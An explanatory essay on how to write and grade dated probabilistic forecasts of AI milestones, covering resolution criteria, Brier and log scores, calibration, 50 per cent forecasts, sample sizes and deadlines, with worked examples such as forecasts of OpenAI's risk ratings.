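# Scoring dated predictions about AI milestones: deadlines, near-even odds and track records

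## What makes a prediction about AI scorable

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often predict that an AI system will reach a particular milestone by the end of a particular year. Researchers, company heads, expert panels and users of forecasting websites all make such forecasts, and some add a probability. When the date arrives, anyone can ask how good the forecast was. Meteorologists had argued over the same question for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to grade forecasts such as "70 per cent chance of rain". Forecasts about AI can be graded with the same arithmetic.

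Scoring a prediction requires a dated claim and a probability. A dated claim states that a named event will happen by a named date, so it turns out either true or false.

### From a slogan to a dated claim

"AI will soon transform mathematics" can't be scored, because it gives no date and "transform" could refer to who finds proofs, how mathematicians check them, or how many students choose the subject. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of forecasting software, gives a narrower example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, so "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these would happen months apart.

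So the forecaster has to pick an event. Suppose the event is that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading research journal, publishes ten papers in which an AI system found the main proof. The forecaster also has to replace "soon" with a deadline, say 31 December 2028. Without a deadline, the claim could come true but could never be proved false, because its author could always answer "not yet".

That is better, but it still fails a test that decision analysts use. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) call it the clairvoyance test in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, a handbook for interviewing experts. A question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what you meant. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether you meant the buying or selling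 price. According to the manual, the closing price of 10,000 bushels in Chicago on 30 June 1980 passes, although a clairvoyant might still need to know the kind of wheat.

Questions about AI can also be too vague to score. *'Operationalizable' questions*, a set of guidelines for people who propose forecasting questions, recommends the clairvoyant test. Its example of a vague question is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that humans did not supply. A clairvoyant with access to every log file would still have to ask what counts as a goal, and when a goal that emerges in training stops being one that humans supplied.

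The journal claim would raise questions too. Do papers from before the forecast count? Does "publish" mean online or in a printed issue? If a mathematician and an AI system worked on a proof together for a month, which of them found it? The last question is hard because nobody outside the collaboration could tell. A forecaster can avoid it by counting a paper only if its text states that an AI system found the proof of a main theorem.

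The claim also needs a source that decides the outcome (the journal's website) and a judge for borderline wording (a mathematician whom the forecaster and the critics both accept beforehand). Some questions can't be scored because their source doesn't provide the answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions, and an expert forecaster checked the outcomes of 100 by hand. Three had no valid answer. In two, the sources that the question allowed never published the data; in the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions, about 8 per cent of questions have historically been annulled.

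The rules that say in advance what counts as the event, which source decides and who judges are the resolution criteria. The resolution is the decision itself: the claim came true, came false or cannot be judged. With its criteria and a probability, the slogan now reads:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, the *Annals of Mathematics* will post on its website at least ten research papers whose text states that an AI system found the proof of a main theorem. The probability of this is 70 per cent. Professor N. will rule on unclear wording.

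A precise claim can miss what the forecaster cares about. The journal might refuse such papers, or authors might stop mentioning AI because everyone uses it, and the claim would then be false even though AI had thoroughly transformed mathematics. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls questions that drift from what the asker cares about "misaligned". The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, treats this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) proposes asking a cluster of small, precise questions, each of which bears a little on the large one. For mathematics, the cluster might add a question about hiring and another about how referees check proofs. This is sensible but laborious, and Tetlock conceded at the time that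 nobody had yet tried it on a large scale. Careful wording also does not prevent every dispute over an outcome.

### Why the probability has to be a number

The forecaster could have written "probably" instead of 70 per cent. The classic warning against this comes from the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility", and a State Department official asked Kent what odds it meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

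Later surveys have found much the same. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people about such phrases, and most of their answers for a "real possibility" again fell between about 20 and 80 per cent.

Even "likely" and "very likely" mean different things to different readers. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several earlier studies and arrives at an average of about 85 per cent for "very likely", but individual readings vary widely around it. Experts' readings vary too. In a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, and one of them put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because even a 10 per cent chance counts as high in avalanche work. "Likely" in a forecast about an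 AI catastrophe could be just as ambiguous for the same reason. Language models' readings also vary. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports how 19 models interpreted 11 such expressions, and "possible" varied most.

A prediction should state its probability as a number in the sentence itself, which leaves little for a word such as "likely" to add. A separate glossary helps less. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. Without any guide, their answers matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. A link to the official table, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. Putting the numbers in brackets right after the words raised the match to 66 per cent.

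Some of Kent's colleagues objected that numerical odds gave language a bogus precision. Their worry is fair, because it is hard to tell a 70 per cent chance of an AI milestone from a 65 per cent one. But even a rough number can be graded roughly, whereas a pundit who said that AI "could" do something by 2028 can take the credit if it happens and deny being wrong if it does not.

### The Brier score and the log score

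Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* = 1 if the claim comes true and *o* = 0 if it comes false. The Brier score is the squared difference:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. For the 70 per cent forecast about the *Annals*, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the ten papers appear in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

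Log score = ln *p* if the claim comes true, ln(1 − *p*) if it comes false

The logarithmic score is at most zero, and scores closer to zero are better. A 70% forecast that the papers will appear scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if they do and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if they do not.

| Stated probability | Brier, claim true | Brier, claim false | Log, claim true | Log, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
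| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

The two scores diverge at the bottom of the table. If a forecaster moves from 99 to 100 per cent on a claim that turns out false, the Brier penalty rises by only 0.02, but the log penalty becomes infinite and no later success can offset it. Tetlock compares rules of this kind to capital punishment. In the top row, a forecaster who says 50 per cent gets the same score whatever happens.

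(Published Brier scores come in two sizes. Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and its figures are double those of the formula above.)

Squaring the difference avoids a problem with a simpler rule, which Zhang and Ding work through in *Scoring Rules*. The simpler rule awards points equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and this rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that snow has a 60 per cent chance expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for saying so, but 0.60 points for saying 100 per cent.

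A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score passes, and the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. The expected score is

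*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster cannot change it by reporting a different probability. The first term is a square, so it is smallest when *p* = *q*, where it equals zero. Someone who believes 70 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 90 per cent to sound decisive, they expect 0.25, the same score they would get by saying 50 per cent without studying the question.

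The log score is strictly proper too. Its expected value is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting the slope to zero gives *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which holds only at *p* = *q*.

The Brier formula also partly answers the complaint about bogus precision, because small errors add little to the penalty. A forecaster who says 70 per cent when 65 would have been right loses (0.05)², or 0.0025, in expectation. Forecasters can do well without telling 65 from 70, as long as they can tell 20 from 80, a distinction that "serious possibility" blurred.

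### Calibration and baselines

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the claims they give a 70 per cent chance will come true. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts in this way. Rain fell 7 per cent of the time when the stated chance was below 20 per cent, which is respectable, but only half the time when it was 80 per cent or more.

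Calibration is easy to mistake for accuracy. LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI forecasters write, has a useful contrast. Person A is always 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time. Person B is always 99 per cent sure and is right 90 per cent of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, yet B is the one to listen to: A's average Brier score works out at 0.24 and B's at about 0.10. (B wins on the log score as well, −0.47 to −0.67, though there the overconfidence costs much more.)

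A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which events are more likely than others. About 29 per cent of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved yes, so someone who answered "29 per cent" to every one would have been perfectly calibrated. That person would have lacked discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. According to Tetlock, the tournament's best forecasters did better than the others on both calibration and discrimination. Barbara Mellers, a colleague on the project, added that they were "much higher" on discrimination, which Mellers called the most important measure.

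The constant answer is useful as a baseline for judging other scores. On those questions, it would have earned a Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, earned a better score of 0.134, so its forecasts clearly reflected some information about the particular events.

The choice of baseline affects how good a forecaster looks. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.095 (on the scale used here). That is 62 per cent below the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent, but 55 per cent below the 0.21 for always saying 30 per cent. Nobody knew beforehand, though, that it would rain 30 per cent of the time. A forecaster who had taken 20 per cent from past records and repeated it would have scored 0.22.

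Weather services can use past records to see how often an event occurs, but an AI milestone that can happen only once may have no such frequency. The grader then has to choose another baseline, such as no change, a continued trend or a market price. This choice can make the same forecaster look better or worse, so it is best made before the outcome is known.

Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions, since easy questions can make a forecaster look skilled. They also warn that the percentage improvement over a baseline is in general not a proper score, even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster may gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. For the Brier score, this gain shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate, but six predictions about AI are too few to rely on that.

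### Predictions without a probability

Many public predictions take the form "AI will do this by 2028", with no probability attached. If such a prediction is precise enough, it can be judged a hit or a miss, and hits can be counted. But a Brier or log score needs a probability, and the forecaster never gave one. Assuming 100 per cent would be harsh, because a single miss would then bring an infinite penalty on the log score. Counting hits also hides the difference between a forecaster who knows the odds and one who is overconfident. Zhang and Ding imagine two people predicting a series of events that each have a 60 per cent chance. One knows this and the other thinks every event is certain. If they can only answer yes or no, both say yes every time and get the same number of hits.

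Evidence about AI forecasts therefore varies in how much grading it allows. In expert panels and surveys, many people answer the same fixed questions, while forecasting platforms and markets collect probabilities on questions with written criteria. Scenarios and public predictions often have to be turned into dated claims after the fact. The two sides of a bet have to agree on terms beforehand, and the odds they accept indicate the range of probabilities each side believes. Disputed resolutions test whether the criteria were good.

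## What a forecast near 50 per cent says and how to grade it

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a list of predictions for 2015, each with a probability. The three he put at 50 per cent all turned out false: that Jeb Bush would be the top-polling Republican candidate for president, that oil would end the year above $60 a barrel, and that Alexander would not get any new girlfriends.

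That looks like overconfidence, though Alexander noted that three claims are a very small sample. If a calibrated forecaster makes three independent claims at 50 per cent, all three will fail one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and all three will succeed one time in eight, so they will all have the same result a quarter of the time. Alexander's readers doubted that anyone could grade a 50 per cent forecast at all, however many claims there were.

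### The same forecast, worded the other way

"No new girlfriends: 50 per cent" is the same forecast as "at least one new girlfriend: 50 per cent". If Alexander had written the second version, the record would have been one right out of three instead of none. Reversing all three claims would have made it three out of three, without changing Alexander's beliefs about Bush, oil or dating.

This problem goes away at other probabilities because Alexander restates any claim below 50 per cent as its opposite before grading it. *2020 Predictions*, the write-up of a later year's list, explains that a 10 per cent claim becomes a 90 per cent claim of the opposite, and a 5 per cent claim becomes a 95 per cent one. He therefore grades every claim in the direction its author thought more likely, however it was first worded. At 50 per cent neither direction is more likely, so the wording depends on habit.

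Readers suggested that Alexander toss a coin to decide which version of each claim to write, say 50.1 per cent instead, or leave the 50 per cent group out. Tossing a coin makes about half of the claims come true in the long run, but it would do that even for someone who knew nothing. Saying 50.1 per cent forces the author to pick a side without giving them a reason to prefer it.

A neater reply is to enter every claim twice, once as written and once negated. "Bush leads" at 50 per cent (false) is paired with "Bush does not lead" at 50 per cent (true). Alexander's 95 per cent claim that Ebola would kill fewer people in the second half of 2015 than in the first is paired with a 5 per cent claim that it would not. In a table kept this way, exactly half of the 50 per cent entries always come true, so nobody can be badly calibrated at 50 per cent or earn credit for being well calibrated there.

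In the introduction to the 2019 results (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020), Alexander asks readers not to complain that 50 per cent predictions mean nothing. He concedes that the complaint is correct, but keeps the predictions because "there are some things I'm genuinely 50-50 unsure of".

I think that concedes too much.

The argument about wording applies to one row of a calibration table, not to the Brier score. Negating a claim changes *p* to 1 − *p* and *o* to 1 − *o*, so the squared difference stays the same. Each of the three failed claims scores 0.25 in either version. Alexander's whole 2015 list scored 0.139, and negating any of its claims would not have changed that score.

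The 50 per cent row can still reveal a bias. Someone who always writes the dramatic version of a claim ("the company will collapse"), and sees only a third of them come true, has learned that they overestimate the chance of dramatic outcomes. By one reader's count, 30 of the 65 claims that Alexander had put at 50 per cent up to 2019 came true, which is close enough to half. In 2020, 2 came true and 7 did not. With nine independent claims, a calibrated forecaster would get two or fewer right about 9 per cent of the time.

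But the claims for 2020 were not independent. Alexander traced most of the year's mistakes to two errors. He expected the COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he failed to foresee a dispute with the *New York Times*. The 50 per cent group also included both Donald Trump's re-election and a Republican hold on the Senate, which tend to go together. Nine claims related in this way provide less evidence than nine independent claims would.

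### A coin and a share price

Some 50 per cent forecasts say a great deal. Compare these two, both made early in 2020:

- This coin will land heads (50 per cent).
- Tesla's share price at the end of 2020 will be between $512 and $514 (50 per cent).

If both forecasts come true, the Tesla one will be more impressive, because anyone would give the coin 50 per cent but hardly anyone would give such a narrow price range more than a percent or two. Defenders of 50 per cent forecasts call a forecast's distance from the baseline its boldness, and this matters far more than its distance from 50 per cent. For example, "A random number from 1 to 100 will fall between 15 and 94: 80 per cent" sounds more confident than the Tesla forecast but has no boldness, because the baseline is also 80 per cent.

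The Brier score gives an exact measure of boldness, the gap between a forecast *p* and the baseline *b*. If *p* is the true probability, the baseline's expected score is worse than the forecaster's by (*p* − *b*)², the square of the boldness. If *b* is the true probability, the forecaster's expected score is worse by the same amount. This possible loss is zero for a 50 per cent forecast on the coin. For the same forecast on Tesla, with a baseline of 1 per cent, it is 0.49², or about 0.24, which is nearly the whole 0.25 difference between always forecasting 50 per cent and forecasting perfectly.

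Suppose someone makes ten independent forecasts like the Tesla one, each at 50 per cent, and five come true. If the 1 per cent baseline were right, the chance of five or more successes would be about 1 in 40 million. But if the forecaster reverses every other claim, so that five of the ten say the price will fall *outside* a narrow range, five will almost certainly come true without any skill. A calibration table would show the same result for both lists, five out of ten at 50 per cent. One defender of 50 per cent forecasts offered a doubter $2,000 for a list of at least ten narrow claims of which 40 to 60 per cent came true.

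This suggests that forecasters should word each such claim so that their probability is above the baseline. For example, a forecaster at 50 per cent should write "Tesla will end between $512 and $514" rather than "Tesla will end outside that range". A grader can also apply the rule afterwards by negating any claim whose probability is below the baseline.

The weak point is the baseline, since an AI milestone may not have an obvious one. Forecasters can choose a baseline that makes them look bold, so it is better if someone else supplies it.

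### Faking a calibration table

Reversing claims can also fake good calibration at other probabilities. A forecaster might start with 120 claims that each have an 80 per cent chance of coming true, reverse 20 of them at random, and label all 120 "70 per cent". On average, 80 of the 100 unchanged claims and 4 of the 20 reversed ones will come true, for a total of 84 out of 120, or exactly 70 per cent.

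In general, if a forecaster reverses a share *f* of claims whose true probability is *p*, the share that comes true is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *f* at one half, this equals one half whatever *p* is. Fifty per cent is special here only because a forecaster can fake a record at that level without knowing anything, whereas faking one at 70 per cent requires knowing that the true figure is, say, 80. Reversals can't raise a record from 80 per cent to 90, because that would take information the forecaster doesn't have.

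The trick worsens the forecaster's Brier score. Honestly giving 80 per cent on all 120 claims would produce an expected score of 0.16, while the doctored list scores 0.21 despite its perfect calibration table.

Some forecasters object that boldness has nothing to do with calibration, and that the Tesla example only shows how impressive a forecast is. They have a point. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to predict that each event will or won't happen, and always gives 50 per cent, is calibrated but unimpressive. A forecaster who is very good at finding evidence but counts each piece four times is impressive but badly calibrated. Graders should measure the two qualities separately, which the Brier score allows.

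### Splitting the Brier score

In an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent on the wet days and 0 on the dry ones, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half the days. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

To find where the difference comes from, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. The average Brier score then splits into three parts:

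Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome variance

The calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between a group's share and the share for the whole set, averaged in the same way. The outcome variance is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is now the share of all the claims that came true. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, proves the identity in a few lines by expanding the squares. (Foster and Hart combine the last two parts into one, which they call refinement.)

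Alexander's three claims from 2015 show what the quarrel over wording was about:

| How the claims are entered | Came true | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0 of 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One claim turned round | 1 of 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Each claim with its negation | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Rewording moves the 0.25 from one column to another and never changes the total.

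Discrimination is zero in all three rows because there is only one group. A 50 per cent forecast can contribute a lot to discrimination when it is mixed with other forecasts. Suppose 29 of 100 questions resolve yes, roughly the proportion among the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated. A forecaster gives 50 per cent on 40 questions, of which 20 resolve yes, and 15 per cent on the other 60, of which 9 resolve yes. The calibration error is zero and the discrimination is 0.029, which lowers the Brier score from 0.206 (for saying 29 per cent every time) to 0.177. About 60 per cent of that improvement comes from the questions marked 50 per cent, because the forecaster correctly identified them as more likely than the rest to resolve yes.

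Calibration is also easier to repair than sorting. If the first weather forecaster had said 75 per cent on wet days and 25 on dry ones, the sorting would still be perfect, and the whole Brier score of 0.0625 would be calibration error. Anyone could remove that error by reading 75 as 100 and 25 as 0. Foster and Hart prove that a version of this repair works without hindsight, by replacing each new forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. Nobody can repair the record of the person who always says 50, because it contains no sorting. Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore advise testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

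Splitting the Brier score into its three parts is no use for a handful of AI predictions. If six predictions have six different probabilities, each group contains one prediction, and the share that came true is either 0 or 100 per cent. The calibration error then equals the Brier score, and the other two parts cancel out.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance. One forecaster says 60 and another says 50. If it happens, the first scores 0.16 against 0.25 and leads by 0.09. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.36 and trails by 0.11. On average the better forecaster gains

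0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01

per question. The standard deviation of that gain on a single question is about 0.098, nearly ten times as large. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides it by √*n*, which gives the standard error. For the average gain to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, √*n* has to be 19.6, so *n* is about 384.

If the true chance is 90 per cent and the better forecaster says so, the lead is 0.24 when the event happens and the deficit is 0.56 when it does not. The average gain is 0.16, the standard deviation is 0.24, and nine questions are enough. The general formula is

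*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.5)²

| True chance, stated correctly | Expected Brier score | Expected gain over always saying 50% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.2496 | 0.0004 | 9,984 |
| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 1,584 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 384 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 9 |

The second column is *p*(1 − *p*), the score that a calibrated forecaster expects. At 60 per cent it is 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 per cent. A well-informed forecaster who faces hard questions can therefore score about the same as someone who gives 50 per cent every time.

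These numbers are on the low side. With 384 questions, the average gain is two standard errors, so the actual gain falls short of that about half the time. Reaching two standard errors four times out of five would take about twice as many questions. On ten questions, the forecaster who correctly says 60 per cent beats the one who says 50 only about 63 per cent of the time. This fits MacKay's rule of thumb for 100 questions. If two people's forecasts differ by about 0.1, the gap between their scores has to exceed 0.02 before it means much, and the expected gap is half that.

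Independence matters even more for AI questions, because one model release can settle a dozen of them on the same day, and a slow year for the whole field can make every milestone miss its deadline. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information about the average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, those 384 questions are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more questions with the same correlation can't raise that number above ten.

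A forecaster can't show skill by saying 52 per cent rather than 50, because testing the difference would take about ten thousand independent AI milestones, and nobody will ever grade that many. The same forecaster, asked twice, may also give answers that differ by more than two points. When Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, forecast 200 hard questions eight times each, its answers to 38 per cent of them fell on both sides of 50. Another model's runs had already tended to disagree on these questions, so that figure overstates how often this usually happens. For a decision, two points matter only if they would change the choice and the choice comes up often. A $100 bet at even odds earns an average of $4 if the true chance is 52 per cent. A casino can profit from that margin over many bets, but someone planning for a single AI milestone makes only one.

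If the baseline is 5 per cent, forecasts of 50 and 52 per cent are both bold, and the difference between them hardly matters.

The chance of a lucky win also tempts people away from forecasts near 50 per cent. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and MacKay says that a winner-takes-all prize removes a proper scoring rule's incentive to forecast honestly. A player in third place who believes that a team has a 55 per cent chance may be more likely to win the tournament by forecasting 100 per cent. Pundits who forecast AI milestones have a similar incentive if the public remembers only the most spectacular correct prediction, because an honest 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25 and never comes first.

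### The score a forecaster should expect

A Brier score of 0.25 might come from a forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance, or from a confident forecaster who was wrong unusually often. One way to tell them apart is to calculate the score each would expect if their probabilities were right, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across all their forecasts.

Suppose someone gives ten claims a 90 per cent chance each and seven come true. Their Brier score is 0.25, but the expected score would be 0.09 if their probabilities were right. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the average score is about 0.076, so the result is about two standard deviations worse than expected, which is decent evidence of overconfidence. Someone who gives every claim a 50 per cent chance also scores 0.25, but that is their expected score.

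The expected score also reflects how hard the questions seemed to the forecaster. A calibrated forecaster expects a score as good as 0.085 if every event looks about 91 per cent likely or 9 per cent likely. The Metaculus average on AI questions, which critics and defenders have argued over, is 0.207, the score a calibrated forecaster would expect from saying 71 per cent each time.

As a target, though, the comparison fails. If the true probability is *q*, the actual score exceeds the expected one by an average of

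(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

This is zero when *p* = *q*, as it should be, but it is also zero when *p* is 50 per cent, whatever the truth. Someone who answers 50 to every question without reading it will therefore match their expected score exactly. A forecaster who is too timid, saying 60 when the truth is 80, will even beat their expected score. The comparison can expose overconfidence, but it should never replace the Brier score.

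### Three forecasts about OpenAI's risk levels

Under its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey, open from November 2024 to January 2025, that asked whether those ratings would rise. One question was whether OpenAI would report a model at medium or higher on cybersecurity, before any safety measures, by 31 December 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later published the median forecasts beside the outcomes. The survey's organisers could not judge the question about persuasion, which had a median forecast of 40 per cent, because OpenAI had dropped that category. The other three questions resolved yes.

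| Rating to be reached in 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Score expected from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Model autonomy: medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.2275 |
| Average | | | 0.2575 | 0.2258 |

Always forecasting 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the medians did. Yet two of the three medians were on the right side of 50, and Epoch AI credits the median forecaster with correctly predicting that the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would rise. That is generous, because a forecast of 60 per cent also gave the opposite outcome a 40 per cent chance. Counting only which side of 50 a forecast falls on treats 60 per cent the same as 99 per cent, and random guesses would get at least two out of three right half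 the time. Epoch AI's overall verdict of a mixed record is fairer.

The score of 0.2575 is not bad either. If the three questions were independent, it is 0.03 worse than the score expected if the medians were the true probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The medians also gave three yeses a chance of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65, or 11.7 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for three coin flips, so the outcomes barely favour one over the other.

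Nearly all the damage to the medians' Brier score comes from the 30 per cent forecast, and the outcome of that question was in doubt for months. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule it ambiguous, because OpenAI had revised its framework in April to track these risks differently. The medians would have scored 0.141 without the question and 0.124 if it had resolved no, and either score would have looked like clear skill. Metaculus' copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, was still unresolved in July 2026 and showed a 10 per cent chance.

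How good the medians look also depends on the baseline. They look excellent against a forecast of no change, which gives each rise a probability of zero and scores 1.0. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* is a tougher comparison. In February 2025, small groups of Metaculus users gave 85 per cent to the cybersecurity question and 25 per cent to the chemical and biological one. They scored 0.29 on those two questions, slightly better than the medians' 0.33. But they made their forecasts after the survey that produced the medians had closed and had seen more of the year's news, so their small lead isn't a fair measure of skill.

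Three questions can count against extreme forecasts. If the questions were independent, someone who had given each rise a 5 per cent chance would have given all three together a chance of 1 in 8,000. Someone who had said 90 per cent each time would have given them 73 per cent, nearly six times the coin's figure. The real evidence is weaker in both cases, because one company rated its own models in all three areas and general progress in AI pushes the ratings up together. It takes far more data to tell middling forecasts from a coin. Even if 60, 30 and 65 per cent were exactly the right probabilities, it would take about 145 independent questions like these for their expected lead over a coin to reach two standard errors.

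## How a deadline changes the score

An AI milestone can arrive on any day, so the choice of deadline affects both the forecast and its score. The survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings all had the same deadline, 31 December 2025. With a deadline of June 2025 or December 2027, the same people with the same beliefs would have given different probabilities, and some outcomes might have changed too.

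### One belief, many claims

A belief about when an event will happen can be drawn as a curve that shows, for each date, the probability that the event will have happened by then, so the curve never falls as the date gets later. Choosing a deadline selects one point on the curve as a dated claim.

The simplest curve has a constant chance per unit of time. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving within two years and, if it doesn't, a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the two years after that. The probability that it arrives within *t* years is then

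*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/2)

| Year | Probability by the end of the year | Probability of arriving during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% |
| 3 | 65% | 15% |
| 4 | 75% | 10% |

Someone who says "29 per cent by year one" may hold exactly the same belief as someone who says "75 per cent by year four", even though the first sounds like a sceptic and the second like an enthusiast.

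Few AI milestones have such a smooth curve. One well-known bet, for example, was about an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so the curve for that milestone rises in yearly steps.

### Median, mode and "could happen by"

The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50 per cent, here the end of year two. The mode is the most likely single date or year, here year one, because the milestone can only arrive in a later year if it hasn't arrived already. Our forecaster can therefore say both that year one is the most likely year and that the milestone probably won't arrive then. "It could happen by March" is an even weaker claim, since the probability passes 5 per cent in the eighth week.

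People do confuse a forecast's mode with its median. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, was set in its lead author's modal year although his median had moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. Several newspapers later compared that mode with a newer median, which exaggerated how far the forecast had moved. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects them but concedes that the group hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

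A grader can score a median by counting the days between it and the actual date, because forecasters expect the smallest error when they state their true median. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, point out that no scoring function makes the mode of a continuous curve the best answer in general. A prize for naming the correct calendar year would encourage people to state their modal year, but if the milestone arrived in 2027, someone who said 2028 would do no better than someone who said 2058.

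### When a deadline passes

Suppose one person gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of the year, another gives it 20 per cent, and it doesn't arrive. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 and the second gave it 0.8, so the odds that the second was right, rather than the first, rise by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If you trusted them equally before, and assume that one of them was right, you should now be 62 per cent confident in the second. If the milestone had arrived, the odds would have shifted toward the first by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and you should have been 71 per cent confident in the first.

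Neither result is strong evidence. Each miss of this kind shifts the odds by a factor of 1.6, so it would take five independent misses to shift them by a factor of ten. The log score measures the same evidence, since the two people's log scores differ after a miss by 0.47, the natural logarithm of 1.6.

A forecaster should also revise their own curve when a year passes without the milestone. If the chance per year is constant and the median is two years away, it will still be two years away after a quiet year, so the median date slips by one year. This curve therefore implies the pattern that critics mock as "always two years away". Each quiet year is still evidence against the forecaster, because it moves the odds by a factor of 1.41 toward someone who said the milestone would never arrive. After four quiet years, the factor is 4.

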